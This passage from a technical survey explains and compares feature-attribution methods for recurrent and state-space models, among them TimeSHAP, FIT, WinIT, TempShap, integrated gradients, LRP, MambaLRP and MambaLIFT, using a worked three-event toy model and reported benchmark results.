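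$$w_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[ v(\text{old}) - v(\text{neither}) + v(\text{both}) - v(\text{new}) \right].$$

TimeSHAP moves the boundary back one event at a time until the absolute value of $w_{\text{old}}$ falls below a tolerance $\eta$. It then keeps or removes all the older events as one group. The number of model runs this search needs is proportional to the sequence length, and each event added to the group halves the number of possible coalitions.

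The older part can score low even when the events in it had an effect. Suppose event 2 erased the whole state instead of half. The older part, events 1 and 2, would then score 0 at the first boundary, and TimeSHAP would group them, although their separate Shapley values are 1 and −1. The group's total is correct, and nothing from event 1 reaches the output, but the analyst would not learn that event 2 erased it.

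### A fraud detector with long account histories

Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. The model was a gated recurrent network that detects bank accounts taken over by criminals. Its data consisted of about 20 million events, roughly 70% logins, 20% transactions and 10% enrolments, which are changes to an account such as a new password or device. On the test set, the model detected 79.9% of the fraud with a false positive rate of 0.89%.

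They drew 1,000 sequences that the model had flagged as fraud and allowed 32,000 coalitions for each. That is roughly enough to try every coalition of 15 events, but the median sequence had 138.5 events. They ran TimeSHAP ten times at each setting and measured the relative standard deviation of the scores, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean.

| Pruning tolerance $\eta$ | Median events to score | Sequences short enough for exact scores | Relative standard deviation |
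|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 138.5 | 10.0% | 1.71 |
| 0.005 | 33 | 27.3% | 1.19 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 36.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

The chosen tolerance of 0.025 is a compromise between detail and stability. At that tolerance, the scores still varied between runs by about as much as their average size. Events with scores close to zero probably account for much of this relative variation, since dividing by a tiny mean gives a large ratio. Pruning removes many such events from the calculation, so the gain in stability shown in the table may be larger than the gain for the scores an analyst would care about.

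Across the flagged sequences, the latest event accounted for 41% of the model's score on average and earlier events for 59%. Most of the earlier events' share came from the preceding four, but some events up to twenty steps back also had high attribution scores. Methods that freeze the state would give the latest event 100%. Bento and colleagues say this of other methods, but ordinary occlusion of the whole sequence would also give credit to earlier events.

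An explanation that looks only at the latest event can miss the events that contributed most to the score. In one account with 286 events and a fraud score of 0.84, the latest transaction contributed 0.001, the transaction just before it contributed 0.24, and an enrolment four events before the latest transaction contributed 0.48. This is a pattern fraud analysts know well, in which a thief changes the account's settings, logs in and then moves money. By the time of the latest transaction, the hidden state already contained enough evidence to flag the account.

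The client's age had a high feature score, and a later audit found that the model's false positive rate differed for older clients. Two other features scored exactly zero everywhere, and the raw data showed that each had the same value in every sequence. These checks against other evidence support the scores more strongly than the analysts' agreement that the explanations looked sensible.

TimeSHAP needs only the model's score for each sequence, but Bento and colleagues' software can also use the hidden state, which makes the calculation much faster. This is presumably because perturbed copies that start with the same events reach the same state, so the software needs to compute that state only once.

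### Which prediction did an observation change?

The fraud study explains one prediction at the end of a sequence. A hospital monitor may instead update its prediction every hour, and a doctor who sees the predicted risk jump wants to know which new measurement caused it. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) presents Feature Importance in Time (FIT), a method designed to answer that question.

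FIT compares three predictions. $P_t$ is the model's prediction at time $t$ with all the data, $P_{t-1}$ is its previous prediction, and $P_t^{(i)}$ is its average prediction when feature $i$ is the only new measurement and a generative model fills in the others. The score is

$$\text{FIT}_{i,t} = \text{KL}(P_t \,\|\, P_{t-1}) - \text{KL}(P_t \,\|\, P_t^{(i)}),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the first and is zero when they match. The first term is the size of the shift in the prediction, and the second is the part of the shift that feature $i$ leaves unexplained.

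Suppose a patient's predicted risk of death rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The total shift, measured as KL divergence in nats, is 0.38. If the new blood pressure alone would have raised the risk to 0.5, the unexplained part is 0.02, and blood pressure scores the difference, 0.36. A heart rate that would have left the risk at 0.2 scores 0, and a temperature that would have lowered it to 0.1 scores −0.37.

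FIT keeps one new measurement and hides the other new ones, so it measures whether that measurement is sufficient to explain the shift. If blood pressure and heart rate would each have raised the risk to 0.6 on its own, both receive the full score of 0.38. Occlusion hides one measurement and keeps the rest, so occluding either one would have no effect.

FIT can't give a positive score to an observation that affects the prediction only later. If the prediction doesn't change at time $t$, the first term of the score is zero, and the second can only lower it. An observation that enters the cell state while the output gate is closed would therefore get no positive score when it arrives. By the time the prediction changes, FIT is scoring newer observations. Tonekaboni and colleagues treat delayed effects as outside the scope of their work, though they suggest ways to extend the method.

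The results also depend on what counts as a correct explanation. In one simulation, a hidden state switches at random, and the label depends on one feature in the first state and on another in the second. FIT scored 0.171 on the area under the precision–recall curve, compared with 0.041 for integrated gradients and 0.025 for an occlusion method that draws replacements from the data. But the ground truth marked a feature as important only at the moment of a switch, although the label continued to depend on that feature until the next switch. This lowers the scores of methods that highlight the feature throughout, and it closely matches FIT's definition of importance.

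Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, extend the approach to later predictions. Their method, WinIT, is short for Windowed Feature Importance in Time. It first hides a feature from time $a$ up to the time $b$ of a prediction, fills the gap with values that a generative model considers plausible given the earlier data, and measures the change in the predicted probabilities. If $D(a, b)$ is the sum of the absolute changes, the score of the observation at time $a$ for the prediction at time $b$ is

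$$I(a, b) = D(a, b) - D(a+1, b),$$

with $D(b+1, b) = 0$. WinIT then averages these scores over the predictions in a window that starts at $a$. It hides a whole stretch of readings because successive readings of the same feature are usually similar. Hiding one blood pressure reading may have little effect if the model can read nearly the same value an hour later.

WinIT's subtraction gives each event the credit it receives when the analyst hides all the events and then restores them in chronological order. In the three-event model, hiding events 1 to 3 changes the final output by 2, hiding events 2 and 3 changes it by 0, and hiding event 3 changes it by 1. Events 1, 2 and 3 therefore score $2 - 0 = 2$, $0 - 1 = -1$ and $1$. A Shapley value would instead average an event's credit over all possible orders.

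Chronological order favours the earlier of two redundant inputs. In the clipped model, event 1 scores 1 and event 3 scores 0, though either is enough by itself. These scores are useful for finding when the evidence first became available, but less useful for finding whether the model still relies on event 3 as a backup.

### A delay of two steps

Leung and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data with three series, each containing random spikes. The label changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in the first series and stays there. In a second version, the label changes two steps after the spike. The network had a single layer of 200 gated recurrent units. The scores, again areas under the precision–recall curve, measure how well each method identified the one spike that caused the change.

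| Method | Immediate effect | Effect after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 |
| Occlusion with random values | 0.187 | 0.005 |
| Occlusion with values from the data | 0.944 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.883 |

DeepLIFT is a backward-pass method that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline input. The delay hardly affected DeepLIFT or integrated gradients, but FIT and both versions of occlusion failed almost completely.

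The result reflects when the methods measured the prediction, rather than a weakness of perturbation itself. For FIT, this follows from the formula, which measures only the prediction at the time of the observation. The occlusion methods probably failed for the same reason, since removing the spike and measuring the prediction two steps later should reveal its effect. WinIT's results support this explanation, because its performance rose sharply as the window grew to three steps, just long enough to include the delayed prediction, and then levelled off.

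Real data rarely come with a known delay, so the analyst must choose the window. On a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, a wide range of windows gave similar results, and the running time grew in proportion to the window's length. Replacing each patient's 50 highest-scoring measurements lowered the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, by 0.099 for WinIT, 0.073 for FIT and 0.020 for integrated gradients. But this test also overwrote every later reading of each chosen feature, which favors methods that select early readings.

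### Scoring each input against each forecast step

WinIT usually averages its scores over several predictions. In a forecast of the next 24 hours, this can hide differences between hours, because yesterday evening's temperature may matter for the first hour and not for the last. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) gives each input cell, which is one feature at one hour, a separate Shapley value for each forecast step. Weather data with 14 features and 24 hours of history has 336 cells, so a 24-hour forecast of one variable has 8,064 scores.

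The method estimates these values by paired sampling, starting from an input of averages. One run of the model returns the whole forecast, so scoring 24 forecast steps takes no more runs than scoring one. Averaging the absolute scores over forecast steps shows when in the past a feature matters, and averaging them over past times shows how its influence changes along the forecast.

TempShap's main scores explain the forecaster's error instead of the forecast itself. The value of a coalition $S$ is

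$$v(S) = -\left(y - \hat{y}_S\right)^2,$$

where $y$ is the true outcome and $\hat{y}_S$ is the forecast with only $S$ in place. A positive score means that the cell made the forecast more accurate. Suppose the true outcome in the unclipped three-event model is 1. The model outputs 2, and the Shapley values for its error are −0.83, 1.17 and −0.33, whereas those for its output are 1.5, −0.5 and 1. Every sign reverses, because the output is too high and only the erasure brings it closer to the truth. Error scores also require the true outcome, so an analyst can't compute them when the forecast is made.

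Zhao and colleagues first checked that TempShap recovers known delays. They trained an LSTM on data where one feature mattered only in a four-step period centred on step 9.5 and another only in a period centred on step 17.5. TempShap placed the centres at 9.7 and 17.0. In another test, two features were nearly identical copies of one signal, with a correlation of 0.98. Removing the features one at a time attributed only 50% of their joint effect on accuracy to the pair, while TempShap attributed 104%.

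That second result depends on treating each cell as a separate input. When Zhao and colleagues removed whole features instead, the exact Shapley values for the pair summed to 347% of its joint effect. Shapley values must add up to the right total across all inputs, but the scores of two inputs need not add up to the effect of removing both.

On real data they compared an LSTM, a Transformer and a linear forecaster, each with 24 steps of history. If steps are numbered from 0 for the oldest to 23 for the latest, equal influence at every step puts the centre of influence at 11.5. The LSTM's centres were 12.5 for weather, 12.6 for electrical transformer temperatures and 14.3 for exchange rates, compared with 11.9, 13.0 and 11.5 for the Transformer. Only the exchange-rate result suggests that the LSTM relied clearly more on recent data, and that centre moved three steps earlier when the replacements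 came from a model of the missing values instead of averages. Older information passes through more updates in an LSTM, so it might be expected to have less influence, but histories of 24 steps may be too short to show much forgetting.

The replacement also changed how well the scores ranked the cells. Zhao and colleagues deleted cells in order of their scores and measured how quickly the forecasts got worse. TempShap's ranking beat the ranking from single removals in 26 of 27 runs when averages replaced the deleted cells, but in only 11 of 27 when the replacements depended on the remaining cells.

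Scoring each forecast step separately also treats neighbouring steps as unrelated. In *A Hilbert-Valued Functional Decomposition Framework for Explaining Time-Dependent Outputs*, Langbein, Koenen and colleagues (2026) argue that if a feature signals a shock at the tenth hour of a patient's forecast, its influence spreads over the surrounding hours. Their framework lets the analyst specify how outputs at different times are related, then uses those relationships to combine the scores.

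### How far back does context matter?

An LSTM's equations allow an early word to affect the output hundreds of steps later, but this may not happen in a trained network. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) tested it on LSTM language models by changing the text before each word and measuring the loss, which is the negative log of the probability the model gave that word. They used news articles from the Penn Treebank and Wikipedia articles from WikiText-2. The context was always existing text, never words the model had generated, so earlier words could affect a prediction only through the network's state.

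In the first test, Khandelwal and colleagues kept only the latest $n$ tokens. Perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss, came within 1% of its full-context value at about 150 tokens for the news articles and 250 for Wikipedia. They summarize this as an effective context of about 200 tokens, which stayed about the same when they changed the size of the network or the number of steps over which training passed derivatives back.

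Individual words differ widely from the average. Removing everything beyond the latest 50 tokens hardly changed the model's predictions of common words, but it needed more than 200 tokens to predict rare words. For determiners such as "the", the latest 10 tokens were enough. An attribution method that ignores distant context would therefore do little harm for most words in a text, but it could miss an important influence on a rare name.

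The next tests changed the order or identity of the words but not their number. Shuffling 20 consecutive tokens raised the loss substantially only when they were the latest 20. Shuffling or reversing all the tokens before the latest 50 had almost no effect. Replacing those distant tokens with random text from the training data did raise the loss, so the network still used information about which words had appeared.

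One possible reason is the form of the cell update. When the forget gates are close to 1, two distant words contribute about the same amounts to the cell state whichever came first, unless their order changed what the network added to it. The state can then preserve the topic of distant text better than its word order.

This also affects what counts as removing a distant input. Swapping two early sentences might have no effect even though the model uses both, while replacing them with unrelated text would. Khandelwal and colleagues similarly found that the effect of dropping words depends on their type. Dropping all the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) more than 5 tokens back raised perplexity by about 65%, compared with 17% for dropping the same number of words at random. Dropping the remaining words, such as prepositions, raised it by about 15%. Beyond 20 tokens, only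 dropping content words had much effect.

Khandelwal and colleagues point out that they never trained the models on shuffled or shortened text, so the measured losses are upper bounds on the importance of the missing information. Some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input. The tests that showed no effect are therefore the most informative, since the model evidently handled the unfamiliar input without needing the original order.

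The 200-token figure is for LSTMs from 2018, and most language models now use other architectures. An analyst who wants to prune a current model's context should repeat the truncation test on that model.

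## How gradient methods assign scores through time

A gradient method can score a whole sequence with one backward pass because the calculation for an early input reuses the derivatives of the later steps. If $S$ is the output of a recurrent network with $T$ steps, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_T} \left( \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t} \right) \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}.$$

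Each factor in the brackets measures how a tiny change in one hidden state affects the next. The first input has $T - 1$ of these factors, and the last has none.

Multiplying many similar factors usually gives a tiny or a huge result. If the hidden state is a single number and every factor is 0.8, fifty steps shrink the derivative to about 0.00001 of its original size. If every factor is 1.1, fifty steps multiply it by about 117. In a plain recurrent network, $h_i = \tanh(W h_{i-1} + U x_i + b)$, each factor is the matrix $W$ with its rows scaled by the slopes of the tanh curve, which never exceed 1. The derivative must therefore shrink with distance if $W$ shortens every vector, but it can grow if $W$ lengthens some vectors, unless the tanh units are on the flat parts of their curves.

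In the three-event model, the factors are $1 - r_2$ and $1 - r_3$, so the derivative of the output with respect to $w_1$ is $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. It is small because event 2 erased half of the state, which also halves the effect of removing event 1. A small derivative for an early input is misleading only if the input still matters.

### Vanishing saliency in LSTMs

In an LSTM, derivatives can pass back through the cell state without vanishing. If the gates are held fixed, the derivative of $c_t$ with respect to $c_{t-1}$ is the forget gate $f_t$. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) explains that when forget gates are at or near 1, the derivative passes back almost unchanged, and the first word of a sentence can receive as much credit as the last.

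Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, argue that gates don't preserve enough of the derivative in practice. They study saliency, the absolute value of the derivative, $|\partial S / \partial x_i|$. According to their derivation, the terms that contain recurrent weights die out over long distances if the largest eigenvalue of those weights is below 1, and each remaining factor is roughly

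$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \left(1 - \tanh^2(c_t)\right) f_t,$$

where $o_t$ is the output gate.

This formula exaggerates the decay. A signal that stays in the cell state passes through the output gate and the tanh only once, when the network reads the state at the end, but the formula applies both at every step. Suppose every forget gate is 0.99 and the rest of the expression equals 0.5. After fifty steps, about 0.3 of the derivative remains along the cell state, while the formula gives less than $10^{-15}$. Whether saliency vanishes in an LSTM therefore depends on the forget gates it learned and can't be determined from the equations alone.

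Ismail and colleagues ran more informative experiments. They generated series of random noise with 100 features and 100 time steps, then added 1 to a block of measurements in one class and subtracted 1 in the other. They compared an ordinary LSTM, an LSTM with self-attention (which combines the hidden states from all steps) and their own design. The table gives the similarity between the saliency map and the absolute input values, with classification accuracy in brackets.

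| Model | Block in steps 0–30 | Block in steps 30–70 | Block in steps 70–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000 (53.4%) | 0.000 (98.6%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| LSTM with self-attention | 0.048 (100%) | 0.048 (100%) | 0.045 (100%) |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 (100%) | 0.124 (100%) | 0.110 (100%) |

The early block is weak evidence against saliency, because the LSTM's accuracy there was about chance and it may not have used the block. The middle block is stronger evidence. The LSTM classified 98.6% of those series correctly, so it must have used the block, yet the similarity was zero to three decimal places. The similarity measure compares the raw sizes of derivatives and inputs, so uniformly tiny derivatives would score near zero even if they ranked the inputs perfectly. But the saliency map that Ismail and colleagues show for one of these series highlights only the last few steps,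 so the ranking was also wrong for that series.

Their remedy, input-cell attention, gives the LSTM access to all the inputs so far at every step. If $X_t$ contains the inputs up to time $t$, the network computes

$$A_t = \text{softmax}\left(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^\top)\right), \qquad M_t = A_t X_t,$$

and feeds $M_t$ to the LSTM in place of $x_t$. Each row of $A_t$ is a set of weights over time, so the derivative can reach an early input directly, without passing through every intermediate state. When they applied the attention only to the last 10 steps, saliency lasted longer but still vanished eventually. The remedy changes the model, so it can't explain an LSTM that someone already uses, and it isn't always an improvement. When the block's position varied between series, input-cell attention reached an accuracy of only 77.6%, compared with 100% for self-attention.

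A test on brain scans shows more directly that an LSTM can use inputs that its derivatives score low. Ismail and colleagues trained networks to identify the task a person was performing from a recording that continued into a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so it contained no useful information. Yet more than 70% of the LSTM's top tenth of features by saliency came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the features that ranked highest in the input-cell network lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%.

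A derivative can vanish because the network has retained no information about the input, in which case removing the input also has little effect on the output. It can also vanish when the output still depends on the input but is insensitive to tiny changes in it.

### From derivatives to attribution scores

Saliency ignores the sign of the derivative and the size of the input. Gradient × input keeps both:

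$$R_i = x_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}.$$

In the unclipped three-event model, the derivatives with respect to $w_1$, $r_2$ and $w_3$ are 0.5, −2 and 1. Multiplying them by the inputs 2, 0.5 and 1 gives scores of 1, −1 and 1. All the other inputs are zero, so their scores are also zero.

With the output clipped at 1, the model is saturated and every score is 0. Output probabilities also saturate, though less severely. Suppose a word raises a class's logit from 0 to 5 in a two-class model while the other logit stays at 0. Removing the word lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.5, an effect of 0.49, but gradient × input on the probability gives only 0.03. Using the logit as the output would give 5 for both methods, but it would not help with saturated units inside the network.

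Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the derivative along a straight path from a baseline $b$ to the input:

$$R_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{b + \alpha(x - b)} d\alpha.$$

In the three-event model, the baseline is zero and all the events grow together. At a fraction $\alpha$ of full strength, the inputs are $w_1 = 2\alpha$, $r_2 = 0.5\alpha$ and $w_3 = \alpha$, and the final state is

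$$h_3 = (1 - 0.5\alpha)\,2\alpha + \alpha = 3\alpha - \alpha^2.$$

The derivative with respect to $w_1$ is $1 - 0.5\alpha$, which averages 0.75, so event 1 scores 1.5. The derivative with respect to $r_2$ is $-2\alpha$, which averages −1, so event 2 scores −0.5. Event 3 scores 1. The scores sum to 2, which is the difference between the output and its value at the baseline.

In the clipped model, the state reaches 1 when $\alpha$ is about 0.38. The derivatives are unchanged below that point and zero above it, so the scores are

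$$2\int_0^{0.38} (1 - 0.5\alpha)\, d\alpha \approx 0.69, \qquad 0.5\int_0^{0.38} (-2\alpha)\, d\alpha \approx -0.07, \qquad \int_0^{0.38} d\alpha \approx 0.38.$$

The scores add up to 1, the clipped output. Event 1 scores more than event 3 because it writes twice as much and, at this low strength, event 2 has erased little of what event 1 wrote.

For a real network, the analyst approximates the integral with a finite number of points. Ten evenly spaced midpoints give 0.72, −0.08 and 0.40 for the clipped model, which add up to 1.04. The analyst can check whether there are enough points by comparing the total with the known difference in output, but this doesn't show whether the baseline was a good choice.

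### When gradients and removals agree

Ancona and colleagues write occlusion in a form that makes the connection with gradients clear. If $x_{[i \to \alpha x_i]}$ is the input with only feature $i$ scaled by $\alpha$, then the effect of setting that feature to zero is

$$S(x) - S(x_{[i \to 0]}) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x_{[i \to \alpha x_i]}} d\alpha.$$

Occlusion is therefore also an average of derivatives. It moves one input while the others stay at their real values, whereas integrated gradients moves all of them together. Gradient × input uses only the derivative at the real input, so it is a first-order estimate of occlusion, and it is exact if the output is linear in that input. The final state of the unclipped model is linear in each event when the others stay fixed, so occlusion and gradient × input both give 1, −1 and 1, even though the events interact.

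These different paths can change which inputs seem most important. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels from an image of a handwritten zero in order of score. Following the occlusion ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the integrated gradients ranking had changed it more. They suggest that several white pixels in the centre mattered together, though none mattered much alone.

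Integrated gradients has a similar connection with Shapley values. Covert and Lee (2022) note in *Propagation-based explanations* that it corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley value, another concept from game theory. The ordinary Shapley value adds each input in a single step, while the Aumann–Shapley value adds all inputs together, gradually and in proportion.

With a zero baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree if the output is a sum of products and no input appears more than once within a product. Both methods then divide each product equally among its inputs, which is why both give 1.5, −0.5 and 1 for the unclipped model. For $x_1^2 x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1, integrated gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3, but the Shapley values are 1/2 each because both inputs must be present for the output to be above zero.

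Clipping also makes integrated gradients disagree with Shapley values. In the clipped model, event 2 has a Shapley value of 0, but integrated gradients gives it −0.07 because it affects the output when the events are at partial strength. At 35% strength, for example, the output is 0.93 with event 2 and 1 without it. Whether this score is an error depends on whether it makes sense for an event to be partly present, which it does for a dose of medicine but not for a word.

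Gradients and perturbations can even give identical scores without any removal. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, compare SmoothGrad, the average derivative over noisy copies of the input, with C-LIME, a continuous version of LIME. C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to the input, weights all the copies equally and fits a linear model with no penalty for complexity. They prove that if both methods draw copies $a$ from the same Gaussian distribution with mean $x$ and covariance $\Sigma$, their expected scores are

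$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f(a)\right] = \Sigma^{-1}\, \text{cov}(a, f(a)).$$

The left side is SmoothGrad, and the right side is the slope of the best linear fit. For example, if the analyst adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to $w_3$ alone in the clipped model, the state falls below the clip in 16% of the copies. The derivative is 1 in those copies and 0 in the rest, so the average derivative is 0.16. A line fitted to the outputs has the same slope. With a standard deviation of 0.5, both scores fall to 0.02.

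Agarwal and colleagues also prove that similar inputs receive similar scores. If the gradient's length never exceeds $G$, moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the expected scores by at most $Gd/(2\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. SmoothGrad still converged faster than the perturbation method in their experiments, probably because each backward pass returns a derivative for every input value, while each perturbed copy returns a single output.

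The equality between C-LIME and SmoothGrad does not extend to the usual form of LIME for text, which removes whole words, whereas C-LIME adds small amounts of noise to numbers. Both C-LIME and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity near the input, so their scores are slopes that have not been multiplied by anything, such as the input value.

### Relevance propagation and gates

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. For a layer that computes $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, Arras and colleagues use the rule

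$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\, \text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

Each unit receives relevance in proportion to what it added to the sum, and the small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. An activation function such as tanh passes its relevance back unchanged. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what the biases and $\epsilon$ absorb. This property is called conservation.

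Ancona and colleagues prove that, in networks without multiplicative units, this form of LRP is the same as gradient × input with the slope of each activation function replaced by its output divided by its input. For a ReLU, the slope and this ratio are equal, so the two methods give the same scores. For a tanh unit with an input of 3, the slope is 0.01 but the ratio is 0.33, so LRP still passes relevance through a saturated unit. The ratio is a problem for the sigmoid function, which outputs about 0.5 for an input near zero, so an input of 0.01 gives a ratio of about 50.

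Gates need a separate rule because ordinary differentiation counts a product twice. If the output is $ab$, gradient × input gives $ab$ to each factor, for a total of $2ab$. DeepLIFT has the same problem if it uses the ordinary derivative for products. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \times \text{ReLU}(x_2)$. At $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, the output is 3, but DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 3. Integrated gradients gives 2.25 and 0.75, which add up to 3.

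The LRP rule that Arras and colleagues recommend for an LSTM gives the gate nothing and passes all the relevance of the product $p$ to the signal:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = 0, \qquad R_{\text{signal}} = R_p.$$

One argument for giving gates no relevance is that they control the flow of information but carry none themselves. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* also gives a mathematical argument. It approximates the relevance of the product by $\text{sigmoid}(z_g) \tanh(z_s)\, c$, where $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the inputs to the gate and the signal and $c$ is a constant, and expands this expression around the nearest point where it is zero. The sigmoid is never zero, so that point has $z_s = 0$ and the same $z_g$. The whole first-order difference therefore comes from the signal. Poerner and colleagues also exclude gates, citing earlier evidence that LRP works poorly on LSTMs when gates receive relevance.

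In the three-event model, event 2 gets no credit if we treat the fraction of the state that survives as a gate. The table compares the results with those of the other methods.

| Method | Unclipped model | Clipped model |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Gradient × input | 1, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5, 1 | 0.69, −0.07, 0.38 |
| LRP with the gate rule | 1, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
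| Shapley values | 1.5, −0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |

LRP matches the Shapley values in the clipped model, where the erasure makes no difference, but in the unclipped model it misses an event whose removal would raise the output from 2 to 3. Similarly, if "not" in "not good" affected an LSTM only by closing a gate on "good", LRP would give all the relevance to "good" and none to "not".

### Holding Mamba's selection fixed

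Mamba contains several products of this kind, because its coefficients depend on the input and another gate multiplies the output of its recurrence. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) identifies three operations where gradient × input fails to conserve relevance, and changes the backward pass for each.

| Operation | Why the total changes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU activation, $x\,\sigma(x)$ | The derivative also counts the change in $\sigma(x)$ | Treat $\sigma(x)$ as a constant |
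| Recurrence | The coefficients $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$ also depend on the input | Treat the coefficients as constants |
| Output gate, $z_A z_B$ | Each factor receives the whole product | Treat half of the product as a constant |

For example, a SiLU unit with an input of 2 has an output of 1.76, but gradient × input gives 2.18. Treating $\sigma(x)$ as a constant restores 1.76. After these changes, the analyst computes gradient × input as usual, so MambaLRP takes one forward and one backward pass. Its rule for the output gate divides the relevance equally between the two factors, whereas the LSTM rule gives it all to the signal.

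Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the rankings by replacing inputs in order of relevance and recording the logit of the predicted class. Their score is the area under the logit curve when the least relevant inputs are replaced first, minus the area when the most relevant are replaced first. A random ranking scores about 0.

| Method | Film reviews (Mamba-2.8B) | Photographs (Vim-S) |
|---|---|---|
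| Gradient × input | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.68 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 1.22 |
| LRP without the Mamba rules | 0.82 | 2.55 |
| MambaLRP | 1.16 | 4.72 |

Removing the recurrence rule lowered the score on photographs the most, from 4.72 to 0.14. The score was 4.02 without the gate rule and 4.62 without the SiLU rule. Derivatives through Mamba's coefficients therefore seem to make the ranking worse overall. Selection may still be important to the model, however. MambaLRP ignores an input's effect on the coefficients, such as the erasure in the three-event model, but its ranking can still do well on average if few inputs act mainly in this way. The comparison included no occlusion or other perturbation scores, so it doesn't show how MambaLRP ranks against them.

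Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used MambaLRP to study how far back a small Mamba language model uses its context. On 127 documents of up to 8,192 tokens, the most relevant tokens were usually among the latest, but some came from all parts of the context. In one case, the model generated 1972 as the year of an album's release, and MambaLRP highlighted dates that appeared much earlier in the text. Replacing those dates and running the model again would directly test whether the answer depended on them.

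### Dividing a product between its factors

Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, a preprint, give Mamba's coefficients a share of the credit instead of holding them fixed. Their method explains the difference between the logit for an image and the logit for a reference image. If a product $ab$ changes from $a^0 b^0$ to $ab$, and $\Delta$ marks the change in each quantity, then

$$\Delta(ab) = b^0 \Delta a + a^0 \Delta b + \Delta a\, \Delta b.$$

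MambaLIFT assigns the first term to $a$ and the second to $b$, and splits the last term, which exists only because both factors changed, equally between them. The amount that Mamba adds to its state is the product of the step size, the input matrix and the input feature. For this product, each pair of factors splits its joint term equally, and each factor receives a third of the term in which all three change. The resulting scores are the Shapley values of the product on its own, but the scores for the whole network are not Shapley values.

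The same rule applies when relevance passes back through the state, where the product is the old state times the fraction carried forward. The equal split amounts to using the midpoint between the baseline fraction and the actual one. Kakati and Puhan compared this with using either fraction alone. All three rules conserve the total exactly but divide it differently, as the three-event model shows. At event 2, the fraction carried forward is 1 for the baseline and 0.5 for the real event.

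| Fraction used to carry relevance | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Rank correlation with MambaLIFT's map on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual (0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Midpoint (0.75) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Reference (1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.54 |

The actual fraction gives the same scores as LRP with the gate rule, and the midpoint gives the Shapley values. The reference fraction assigns everything event 1 wrote to event 1 and the whole loss to event 2, as if the events had returned in chronological order. The correlations in the last column come from VMamba, an image classifier that scans each picture in four directions. They show that the choice of rule matters in a trained network, but they don't establish which rule is best, because Kakati and Puhan compared the alternatives with their own map rather than testing each one by removing pixels.

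They did test the complete method that way, on 1,000 images they had not used to choose its settings. The score is again the area between the two removal curves.

| Method, with mean-colour replacement | VMamba-T | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, mean-colour baseline | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients, four noise baselines | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| MambaLIFT | 4.16 | 3.81 |

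MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP was statistically significant for both models, though small for VMamba-B. The lead nearly disappeared when blurred pixels replaced the removed ones, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.003 to 0.118 for VMamba-T and −0.029 to 0.087 for VMamba-B. By the criteria Kakati and Puhan set in advance, MambaLIFT was no worse than MambaLRP on the smaller VMamba-T and equivalent to it on the larger VMamba-B. Changing the baseline affected the results of integrated gradients by much more than the difference between MambaLIFT and MambaLRP.

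MambaLIFT's maps also depend on the reference. Replacing a mean-colour reference with a black one barely changed the average difference in logits, from 8.94 to 8.93, but the rank correlation between the two sets of maps was only 0.11. All the tests used images and models with a one-dimensional state and no output gate, so the results may not carry over to Mamba language models.

### Exact totals and the effects of interventions

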